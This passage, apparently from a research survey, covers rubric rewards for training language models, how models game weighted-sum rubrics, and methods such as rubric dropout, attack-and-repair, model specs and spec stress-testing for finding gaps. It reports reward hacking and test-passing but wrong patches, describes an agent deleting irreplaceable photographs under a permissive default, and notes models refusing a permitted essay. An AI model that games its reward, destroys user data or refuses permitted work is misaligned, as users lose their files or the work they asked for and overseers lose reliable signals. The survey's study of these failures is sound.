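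Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a judge can apply a rubric correctly and still prefer answers that the same judge would otherwise rate as worse. They did not vary the rubric, so they could not show which of its features was responsible. The later study changed one feature at a time and repeated each run, so it gives good causal evidence that the weighted sum does harm, at least for small Qwen models in medicine and dialogue. Regrouping the criteria removed only a third of the loss, so the study does not show that the criteria were complete.

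Two of its other results don't isolate the effect of the arithmetic either. A judge that gives one overall score can mark an answer down for padding even if no criterion mentions it. A failure clause can also add a fault that the original list left out, so it is in effect an absence criterion.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the two remedies worked better together than either alone. Rubric writers should add the most important things to avoid and prevent minor criteria from offsetting failure on a decisive one.

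Grouping has a drawback that the study did not measure. In Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis, the most common error was giving credit for a criterion with several requirements when the answer met only some of them. A conjunctive group is this kind of criterion, and ProRubric's judge gives one verdict per group. It may be safer to have the judge mark each criterion separately and use ordinary code to check whether every criterion in the group is met.

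### Testing a reward before training

A rubric's author can find some of these problems without training a model, by editing answers and seeing how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, made one kind of edit at a time and scored each answer before and after. The table gives the average change in score on a scale of 0 to 100.

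| Edit | Weighted sum | Same wording, grouped | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last row shows how much the score moves when nothing important has changed, so differences of about a point mean little. Under the weighted sum, an answer gains 7.3 points by adding a name and loses only 0.9 by omitting its key advice, so a model could raise its score by doing both. The needless test doesn't lower the score because no criterion penalizes it.

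Deleting the key advice lowers all three rewards only slightly. In the grouped versions, this may be because many answers had already failed the relevant group and had no credit left to lose. An author who saw this result would want to repeat the deletion on answers that complete the group.

The test shows which changes to an answer raise the reward, but this does not always predict what training will damage. Adding relevant material that no criterion requested raised the weighted-sum reward by about as much in writing (18.9 points) as in dialogue (17.9), yet training improved writing and made dialogue worse. In science, naming an item earned no reward, but appropriateness still fell. The test also covers only the faults that someone thinks to try. However, it needs only a few hundred answers and the judge that training will already use, so there is little reason to skip it.

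### Dropping criteria at random

A model can learn one trick that raises its score on every question. If many rubrics include "well organised", for example, it can open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such tricks less reliable by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to a question are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable.

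Randomly dropping criteria during training does not change which answers training favours on average, but it adds noise, especially for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose training drops each criterion half the time, and two answers are each 4 points ahead of the group's average. The first answer's lead comes from a single criterion, and the second's comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. The variance of the lead is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4² = 4 for the first answer and 0.5 × 0.5 × (1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 1 for the second, so training reinforces the second answer more consistently.

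Yang, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the training judge's scores kept rising as training continued, but the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell. The last three columns give the stronger judge's average score late in training.

| Model and subject | Best score at any point, no dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
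|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline in most cases, though each result comes from one run. In every row, stopping ordinary training at its best point would have worked better than continuing with dropout, so dropout is most useful when that point is unknown. Mahmoud and colleagues offer one way to find it, which is to compare the probability the model assigns to a set of its own answers with and without the rubric in context. In all four of their main runs, the gap between the two reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

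Results depend on what share of the criteria is dropped and which ones. In medicine, the 8B model did slightly worse with 60% dropped than with none dropped. Rubrics can also contain overlapping criteria. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, so a trick that satisfies them usually still earns some reward. Removing similar criteria together worked better in both subjects and at all three model sizes. A different method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's answers, scored 27.0 in medicine, below the 28.2 scored with no change.

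Dropout cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote. If no rubric penalises a false aside, neither does any random part of one.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Other methods try to find the missing criteria. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models to attack a rubric and repair it before training begins:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but do the task badly.
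2. The judge checks that the answer earns full marks, and another model checks that its fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. An answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a check for that error. The new check improves the rubric but would not catch a false statement about the city's population.

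Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured rubric quality on nine sets of paired answers by counting how often a rubric gave the better answer the higher score. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt were right 70.1% of the time, the best competing method reached 74.0%, and repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing out bad answers. The repaired rubrics were barely longer, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria rather than more of them.

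The benefit in training was smaller. Models trained on repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, but sometimes by a fraction of a point. The method also depends on the model that confirms the faults, since its mistakes can lead to criteria that penalise good answers.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) provides a harder test, with 169 impossible tasks, each with a list of the claims that the evidence permits and prohibits. A good rubric should reward an honest answer over one written to exploit the rubric. On 45 selected tasks, even the best generator's rubrics were exploited 36% of the time, while rubrics that followed the lists of claims were never exploited. But the rate for one generator ranged from 33.3% to 75.6% when the researchers kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the set-up of the final check. A single figure from a test like this therefore means little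 without a description of that check.

### Revising a rubric during training

Some faults appear only during training, so other researchers revise the rubric as the model changes. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) compare pairs of answers at each step, one from the current model and one from an earlier version. A language model lists the differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. Eight comparisons per question yield about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed.

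Rezaei and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of listed and missing criteria, then

error in the training direction ≤ C × total weight of the missing criteria

The error is the distance between the update that training makes and the one it would make with the full list of criteria. C depends on how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a true criterion with the right weight lowers the limit on the error, though it may not always reduce the actual error. The result does not protect against adding a false criterion.

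Rezaei and colleagues' own example shows why that matters. A rubric for a question about how to test for carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. The claim of specificity is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Rezaei and colleagues present it as a useful quality that the rubric fails to reward, but a criterion based on this difference would reward a false statement.

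In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on general questions and tested on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model.

| Training | Win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written rubrics plus a fixed set of general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| New criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
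| New criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 |

With fixed human-written rubrics, the win rate rose by 16 points, but the gain disappeared after adjusting for length. New criteria produced a small gain that remained after the adjustment. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a separate model trained on expert rubrics improved from 36.2% to at most 38.1% with the new criteria.

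Other systems differ in what prompts them to revise a rubric. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to write research reports and, according to a survey of rubric methods, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), keeps adding negative rules for the exploits that appear during training. This is a practical way to build a list of things to avoid, because people don't have to predict every fault in advance. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) revises a rubric when the rewards stop distinguishing between answers, and *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer and the model against each other within each step.

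A rubric that changes this often can drift away from what its author wanted. *MetaRubric* (2026) therefore preserves the original requirements while it revises and reweights the criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) discourages unnecessary criteria when it compares two versions of a rubric. Revision also makes the training reward a poor measure of progress, because the same score can mean different things at step 100 and step 500. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring progress on separate questions with fixed, human-written criteria.

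## Writing rules for situations the rules do not mention

A rubric covers one question, but developers also write general rules of conduct for a language model to follow in every conversation and task. Nobody can foresee every situation the model will face, so developers have to decide what it should do in situations the rules don't cover. Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts.

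### Why contracts leave things out

A complete contract would state what each party must do and what each receives in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties presumably don't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

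Economists have proposed several reasons for such gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most of them also apply to reward functions. The table illustrates four of these reasons.

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Nobody thought of a hurricane | Nobody thought of a vase |
| Cost of drafting | Clauses for every kind of spoilage would cost more than the peas | Penalties for every object in the room would take months to write and test |
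| Terms that nobody can enforce | A court can't tell whether a worker really tried | Engineers can't reliably measure whether a self-driving car is considerate to other drivers |
| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designer expects to change the reward after a trial |

Sometimes it is better to leave out a term that would be easy to enforce. A school that pays teachers according to test scores encourages them to spend time on test practice rather than creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary avoids this. A garage that pays mechanics for each repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that nobody needs. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer of a self-driving car may have to weaken the reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that an unreliable reward for considerate driving has some effect.

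When a dispute reveals a gap in a contract, a court can fill it with an implied term, based on what law or custom would normally require. Often the parties never reach court, because they share enough norms to predict how it would rule. Knowing this when they sign makes them more willing to accept an incomplete agreement.

### The worker and the vase

Suppose a person takes the earlier robot's job of carrying boxes across a room. Her contract pays a fixed sum per box and does not mention vases. She will still walk around a vase in her path, because if she broke it, her employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, other people might criticise her, and she would probably feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as an implied term of her contract that penalises breaking the vase. The robot has only its reward function, which includes no such penalty. Hadfield-Menell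 and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

They do not propose writing those norms into the system, which they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. Whether the worker should knock over the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, she should knock it over if she has to. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods, the answer is much less clear. A general penalty for changing the room can't distinguish these cases.

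A system would instead need to predict whether the people around it would condemn an action, and to treat that condemnation as a reason not to take it. Children develop both abilities early. Very young children spontaneously object when someone breaks the rules of a game they have just learned, and by age three they understand that some rules apply only in certain contexts.

### What language models change

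Language models have largely acquired the first ability. Their training text is full of people describing, following and arguing about norms, and a current model can easily infer that a worker should not break a vase. This weakens the 2018 argument, which concerned robots that had little information beyond their reward.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that Hadfield co-wrote, argues that the contract between developer and model is still incomplete. A rule against "harmful bias", for example, leaves both words undefined. Norms also vary between places, so a model that suggests an evening at a bar may give bad advice where alcohol is illegal. Stanczak and colleagues want a wider range of people to help settle such questions, but leave the technical details to later work.

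Language models have made less progress on the second ability, acting on the norms they recognise. When Lin and colleagues warned agents that missing evidence did not imply safety, the warning had no clear effect on how often the agents acted. Training can also erode a model's existing good behaviour. For example, a medical model became less accurate when Mahmoud and colleagues trained it on rubrics.

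The 2018 argument therefore still applies to a numerical reward, which gives an unlisted effect a weight of zero. It applies less to rules written in ordinary language, because a model can interpret them in light of their purpose. But developers use rewards to train models to follow the written rules, so gaps in the reward can still affect how a model interprets the rules.

AI systems also lack the institutions that make incomplete contracts workable. A court is independent of both parties and can order one of them to pay. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that such penalties are hard to transfer to AI, since a model has no wages to lose. The company that writes a model's rules usually also decides what they mean in a new case. Damages that would compensate a buyer for rotten peas also can't restore a deleted file that had no backup.

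### Four defaults for a full disk

Suppose a user tells an agent to free 50 GB on a computer. The agent's rules allow it to delete temporary files, which take up 20 GB, and forbid it to delete anything in the Documents folder. The agent then finds three folders that no rule mentions:

- "Installers" (20 GB) contains set-up files that the user could download again.
- "Previews" (15 GB) contains files that a video program could rebuild in an hour.
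- "Old phone" (25 GB) contains the only copies of the user's family photographs.

The author of the rules could have chosen any of four defaults for these folders.

| Default | What the agent does | Space freed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Deletes the largest folders first until it has enough space | 65 GB | The photographs are gone |
| Forbid | Stops after the temporary files | 20 GB | The user has to find the other 30 GB |
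| Ask | Lists the three folders and waits, and the user keeps only the photographs | 55 GB | The user's time, and the disk may fill up during the wait |
| Act on the stated purpose | Deletes the installers and previews because the user can replace them | 55 GB | A wrong guess about "Old phone" would destroy the photographs |

Any default for situations the rules do not mention implies something about whether the rules are complete. Permitting everything that is not prohibited treats the list of prohibitions as complete, while forbidding everything that is not permitted treats the list of permissions as complete. An agent that asks for guidance when neither list covers a situation treats both as partial.

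Whether a question is worth asking depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an interruption takes 2 minutes of the user's time, and downloading the installers again would take 10. If the user's answer is always right, the agent should ask about the installers only if there is more than a 20% chance that the user wants to keep them, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. If losing the photographs would be as bad as losing 100 hours (6,000 minutes) of work, the threshold is 2/6,000, so the agent should ask unless it is more than about 99.97% sure that the user doesn't want them. An agent can be wrongly confident, though, for example because a folder called "Old phone" looks like a spare copy.

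Asking also becomes less effective with repetition. If the agent asked about 4,000 files one at a time, the user would soon approve each request without reading it. The user is much more likely to think carefully about one question covering three folders.

A reversible action often makes the choice unnecessary, but it doesn't here. Moving the photographs to the recycle bin would protect them but leave the disk just as full. Moving them to a cloud service would free the space but send private pictures to another company without the user's approval.

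Economists who study incomplete contracts offer a principle for choosing between these defaults. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the finding that authority over whatever a contract leaves open should go to the party whose unlisted decisions have the greater effect on the joint result. Only the user knows which photographs matter, so the user should decide what happens to them. The agent can find out whether the video program will rebuild its previews, and little depends on the answer, so it can decide about the previews without asking.

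### How OpenAI and Anthropic handle silence

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for its models, ranks instructions by authority. "Root" rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and then by guidelines that context can override. The October 2025 edition, since replaced, did not set the same default for every situation its rules left out (OpenAI, 2025).

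| Type of gap | Default |
|---|---|
| A user pastes an error message and asks nothing | Act on the likely purpose and explain the error |
| A request is unclear | Make a safe guess, state the assumptions and ask if necessary |
| An agent is unsure what the user values | Be cautious, above all about irreversible costs |
| An action falls outside the scope the user agreed to | Don't take it without approval, even if it would help |
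| Two root rules conflict | Do nothing |

The agreed scope is a short list, for one task, of what the agent may try to achieve, which side effects are acceptable, when it must stop and ask, and when its authority expires. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes the dates, the area for the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. The user can review these few items far more easily than a general list of everything an agent might do wrong.

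OpenAI also considered cases much like the full disk. One example is an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. When a user asks for help with a crowded inbox, OpenAI recommends that the assistant archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the user which newsletters it would cancel.

The model could use a user's purpose to interpret instructions but not to add goals. For instance, if a user describes a conflict with a colleague, the model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never send a message on its own initiative.

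OpenAI gave judgement a more prominent place in the Model Spec edition of October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new edition is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also added a default that models should follow relevant social norms. This default resembles the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had in mind, because the model has to work out which norms apply.

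The new edition also limits that judgement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the edition's warning that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", in cases nobody fully anticipated. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise the overlooked consequence and leave the decision to the person. Under this rule, the disk agent would point out that "Old phone" may hold the only copies of some photographs, and would delete them if the user still wanted to.

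OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it may make little difference because users could already authorise particular side effects.

Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document that sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its model, Claude, with "a thorough explanation of our intentions and the reasons behind them". Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. Reasons can help in cases that a rule doesn't cover. An agent told only not to delete anything in Documents has no guidance about "Old phone". If it also knows that the rule is meant to protect files the user can't replace, it has a reason to leave the photographs alone.

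### Detailed rules or general purposes

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the case for detailed rules. They make a model's behaviour more predictable, and they help people tell whether a surprising response is a fault or what the company intended. A good rule lets one person write a response that another will recognise as clearly allowed or clearly forbidden. "Be honest" fails this test because it doesn't settle, for example, whether a polite white lie is acceptable. (OpenAI's rules forbid such lies.)

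Even a highly capable model needs rules more specific than "be helpful and safe". OpenAI accepts that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in subjects like mathematics, where success has an objective test, but intelligence does not settle trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse, and the public would have no specific rule to dispute.

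Even detailed rules don't cover every situation. OpenAI describes the Spec as aiming to be "a complete list of high-level policies relevant for evaluation and measurement", but does not claim that anyone could "write down everything that matters", so the list of categories is meant to be complete while the list of cases is not. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs case law, and includes worked examples that serve as precedents. Mowshowitz objects that many of the examples added in October 2026 have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. For the disk agent, an example about "Old phone" would be much more useful than one about deleting this year's tax records.

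Some detailed rules also become unnecessary. OpenAI used to tell models to show their work before answering questions that required calculation, but it reports that newer models learn to do this during training. In October 2026, it retired much of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI went too far by treating "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style, since both express values that could guide a model where no rule applies.

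Rules that state a general purpose cover more situations, but compliance with them is harder to verify. A program can search an agent's log for deletions in the Documents folder, but reviewers have to judge whether the agent respected what the user cared about, and they may disagree.

The available measurements mostly test how well models follow existing rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from published guidelines, using language models to write the test questions and judge the responses. It found gaps of up to 20 percent in how consistently models followed the statements. GPT-4.1, for example, gave a user unrealistic guarantees despite a guideline that it should be "rationally optimistic". OpenAI released its own tests in March 2026, with a few scenarios for as many of the Spec's provisions as possible. Its newer models complied more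 often, partly because the tests judged older models by rules written after they were trained.

GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* concludes that public evidence of compliance still has "significant gaps". A rule-writer would also want to know whether detailed rules or explained purposes lead to better behaviour in cases that neither mentions, but these tests were not designed to compare the two. Researchers can at least look for such cases by generating many scenarios. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers have little independent guidance on writing model specs, and lists eight open problems.

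Until there is better evidence, it makes sense to combine the two approaches and choose a default for each type of gap. The disk agent's instructions could read:

1. Delete temporary files. Never delete anything in Documents.
2. The purpose is to free 50 GB without losing anything the user can't replace.
3. If no rule mentions a folder, delete it only if you have confirmed that the user can download or rebuild its contents within an hour.
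4. List all other folders in one message and wait. If the user does not reply within 12 hours, stop and leave them alone.

A program can check the first and last instructions against the agent's log. The other two depend on judgement, so a tester should stage difficult cases, such as a folder of irreplaceable files named "Backup copy 2".

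## Searching for cases the specification omits

Testers can only set up a case that someone has thought of, such as a folder of irreplaceable files named "Backup copy 2". To find cases they haven't thought of, specification writers can look at where AI systems disagree, how rival solutions differ, which of their own rules they haven't written down, and what goes wrong in use.

### Comparing systems that should agree

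If several models trained on the same rules respond to a request in very different ways, the rules may not settle what to do. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used this idea to look for faults in the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
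2. Language models wrote a user request for each pair that forced a choice between the two values. They also wrote two versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. One request asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats.
3. This produced over 410,000 usable requests, of which about 300,000 were different enough from one another to draw different behaviour.
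4. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
5. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from one that strongly opposes the value (0) to one that strongly favours it (6). It then matched each real answer to the closest description.

The disagreement score for a request is the larger of two standard deviations, one for the twelve models' scores on each value. If six models score 1 on a value and six score 5, the standard deviation is 2. Zhang and colleagues count 1.5 or more as high, which is possible only if at least two models differ by at least 3 points. At least one pair of models diverged significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on over 70,000.

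To test whether disagreement was a sign of faults in the Model Spec, the researchers examined five OpenAI models that were supposed to follow it. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was also one of the five models under test, judged each answer by majority vote. An answer failed if it broke the spec or if its compliance was unclear.

| Source of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five answers fails | All five fail |
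|---|---|---|
| All generated requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because if five very different answers all fail, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. All five failed about 5 times as often when the OpenAI models disagreed strongly as they did in the full set. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

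A high score alone doesn't show whether two rules contradict each other or a rule is missing. Zhang and colleagues told these apart by reading examples and checking whether the answers complied.

| Answers | Compliance | Likely fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | All fail, by breaking different rules | Contradiction | Giving risky information that a researcher might need breaks a safety rule, and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions |
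| Differ | All comply | Missing detail | Every model refuses to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggest other ways to stay safe |
| Either | Judges disagree | Ambiguous wording | A science curriculum leaves out evolution, and the judges can't agree whether an omission is a factual error |
| Agree | All fail | Conflicting rules or a shared training fault | Every OpenAI model refuses to write an essay against vaccines, although the rules allow any point of view |

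An author can resolve a contradiction between two rules by ranking them or adding an exception, but needs to write a new rule or example where detail is missing.

The failure rates depend heavily on the judges, and any two judges agreed only 68 to 77% of the time. If one judge's objection were enough to fail an answer, all five answers would fail in 49.4% of the highest-disagreement cases instead of 9.7%. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the requests press for a choice. When *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing two values in the abstract, they did so in 48 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model.

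As the vaccine example shows, models trained in similar ways can all agree on a wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 requests cause high disagreement, and all five answers fail on 5% of those and on 0.7% of the rest. Reading the 1,000 would reveal 50 failures but miss 63 among the other 9,000. It makes sense to read the requests with high disagreement first, but reviewers also need a random sample of those where the models agree. The test also included few requests about biological or chemical weapons, because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write them.

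### Finding inputs that separate two solutions

An auditor who has a correct solution to a task can search for inputs on which a new solution behaves differently. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark in which human audits had already found many faulty tests. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a patch for each task, and 425 (85.0%) passed the benchmark's tests.

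An AI auditor then tried to write a new test for each accepted patch. A test qualified only if the model's patch failed it and the original developer's patch passed it. Only 291 of the 425 patches survived, so the auditor found a qualifying test for 134 of them, or 31.5%. (Ma and colleagues give the figure as 26.8%, which is the drop as a share of all 500 tasks.)

This is about four times the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues found in a similar search of patches by GPT-5.6 Sol. The patches came from different models, and the criteria also differed. Yao and colleagues counted only departures from behaviour that the task description required, whereas Ma and colleagues counted any difference from the developer's patch. If the description doesn't say what to do with an impossible date, two reasonable patches may treat it differently, so the 31.5% probably includes some acceptable patches.

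Those cases also help someone repairing a specification, who can ask which behaviour the author wanted in each case. If only one is acceptable, the author should state it and add the test. If both are acceptable, the author can record that so nobody later mistakes either for a fault.

The method can't find a fault that both solutions share. If the developer's patch and the model's patch both crash on an empty file, a test with an empty file won't distinguish them. The method also needs a reference solution, which is available for most coding benchmarks but not for new work.

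### What a formal specification adds

A test checks a program on one input at a time. A formal specification states a requirement mathematically, so a computer can check a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input.

One of the tasks concerns matplotlib, a plotting library that sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's edges from too few points. The formal specification requires the program to return a box that meets two conditions:

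- Every point lies inside the box or on its edge.
- Each side of the box touches at least one point.

If the author had forgotten the second condition, a program that always returned a box a thousand times too large could still have a valid proof, because a proof covers only what the formal specification states.

Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks and searched them for such omissions. The original faulty code had to fail the specification, and so did nearly all versions made by introducing one small change into the correct code. AI auditors also tried to write a wrong program that met every condition. People who write ordinary test suites can use the same checks without formal mathematics.

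The table shows how Claude Opus 4.8 performed with different kinds of help. The ranges cover three verification tools. The last column adds a stricter check, which was the auditor's search in the first and third rows and a proof in the last two.

| Help given | Passes the hidden tests | Passes the stricter check too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| Where in the code the fix belongs | 88.2% | Not applicable |
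| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% |
| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |
| Tools to write and check its own formal specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |

A correct formal specification raised the pass rate by about 10 points, though about 3 of those could come from revealing where the fix belongs. Many patches based on structured English failed the audit, so Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that tests leave. But the audit could use any input on which a patch differed from the developer's, while the proof covered only the conditions in the formal specification. The experiment doesn't show how many proved patches would have passed the same audit.

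The model gained nothing from writing its own specification. In a separate test, auditors rejected 44% of the specifications it wrote from the task description. The most common fault, in 42.5% of them, was covering only part of the required behaviour. Formal language makes the stated requirements precise but does not reveal missing ones. For example, if a fix involves three functions and the specification describes two, the program can have a valid proof and still be wrong in the third.

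Some requirements also don't fit this type of specification. Ma and colleagues could not write one for 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, mostly because the fix only moved or renamed code.

### Writing the rules before the tests

Another way to find omissions is to list every rule a solution must follow and write a test for each. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) measured how much such a list helps. Two Claude models wrote 48 short programs from brief requests, and 30 had bugs. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote tests for all the programs under three conditions, with the same number of tests in each.

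| What the tester received | Buggy programs caught | Programs correct after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| The request and a reminder to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| The request and a list of rules, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Since 38% of the programs were correct to begin with, tests based on the request alone achieved nothing. Doubling the number of tests caught only three bugs.

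One task was a function called `clamp`, which forces a number into a range. With limits of 0 and 10, it turns 12 into 10. If someone enters the limits in the wrong order, as in `clamp(5, 10, 0)`, a typical buggy version returns 10 instead of raising an error. The list included the rule that reversed limits must cause an error, so the tester tried them and caught the bug every time. With only the reminder, it caught the bug in two of six programs. On a task about splitting a list into pages, the tester needed only the reminder to catch a missing check for page numbers below 1 in all six.

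The content of the rules mattered more than their format. A tester that received the same rules as a paragraph caught 27 of the 30 bugs, while one that planned its own list of behaviours from the request caught two. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the list, the number of bugs caught fell from 30 to 6. The tests found violations of rules that someone had already written, so a person has to look for missing rules while writing the list, for example by asking what should happen if each input is empty, negative, repeated or inconsistent with another input. Models can draft the list, but they tend to restate the normal behaviour and leave out error cases.

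A rule also needs the right test. One rule required lists to be split into chunks of at least one item. The tester tried a size of 0, which already caused an error, and so failed to catch a program that accepted −1.

The researchers wrote most of the tasks, rules and final checks themselves, which could have favoured the list. However, the gap was even wider on six tasks based on published standards, where the list caught every bug and the reminder caught 32%. On eight tasks where the algorithm was the hard part, the models made no mistakes, so neither method had any bugs to catch.

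Testers without the rules sometimes rejected correct programs. One function turns a positive whole number into a spreadsheet column name, so that 1 becomes A and 27 becomes AA. Three separate testers tried 0 and expected an error, but the reference program returns an empty string. Haeri and Ghelichi count this as a false alarm. Across three tasks of this kind, testers rejected correct code in 33% of checks because of such mistakes. Testers with the rules never rejected correct code on these tasks, but they would not have tried 0, since the rules don't mention it.

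Someone searching for omissions would count the 0 as a discovery, because the specification doesn't state what should happen. Using both kinds of tester therefore makes sense. Tests based on the rules can be used to decide whether a program passes, and the author can treat the unexpected cases that the other tester finds as questions about the specification.

### Collecting surprises from use

Real use produces cases that neither the author nor a model invented. The simplest way to collect them is to add an "other" category with a text box to every marking form. Suppose reviewers check 500 runs of the disk-cleaning agent and choose "other" 20 times. If eight of the comments describe the agent deleting another user's files, the author has found a missing rule. Without the "other" category, reviewers would have had to put these cases in a category that didn't fit or leave them out.

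Incident reports reveal omitted cases through failures that reach users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company first released to a limited group of its staff. The model failed in ways the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

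Users don't report every problem, so OpenAI also has AI models review conversations for violations of its Model Spec. Conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain a violation, so they are a good place to start. The reviewers also found problems that users didn't seem to notice, so checking only those conversations isn't enough.

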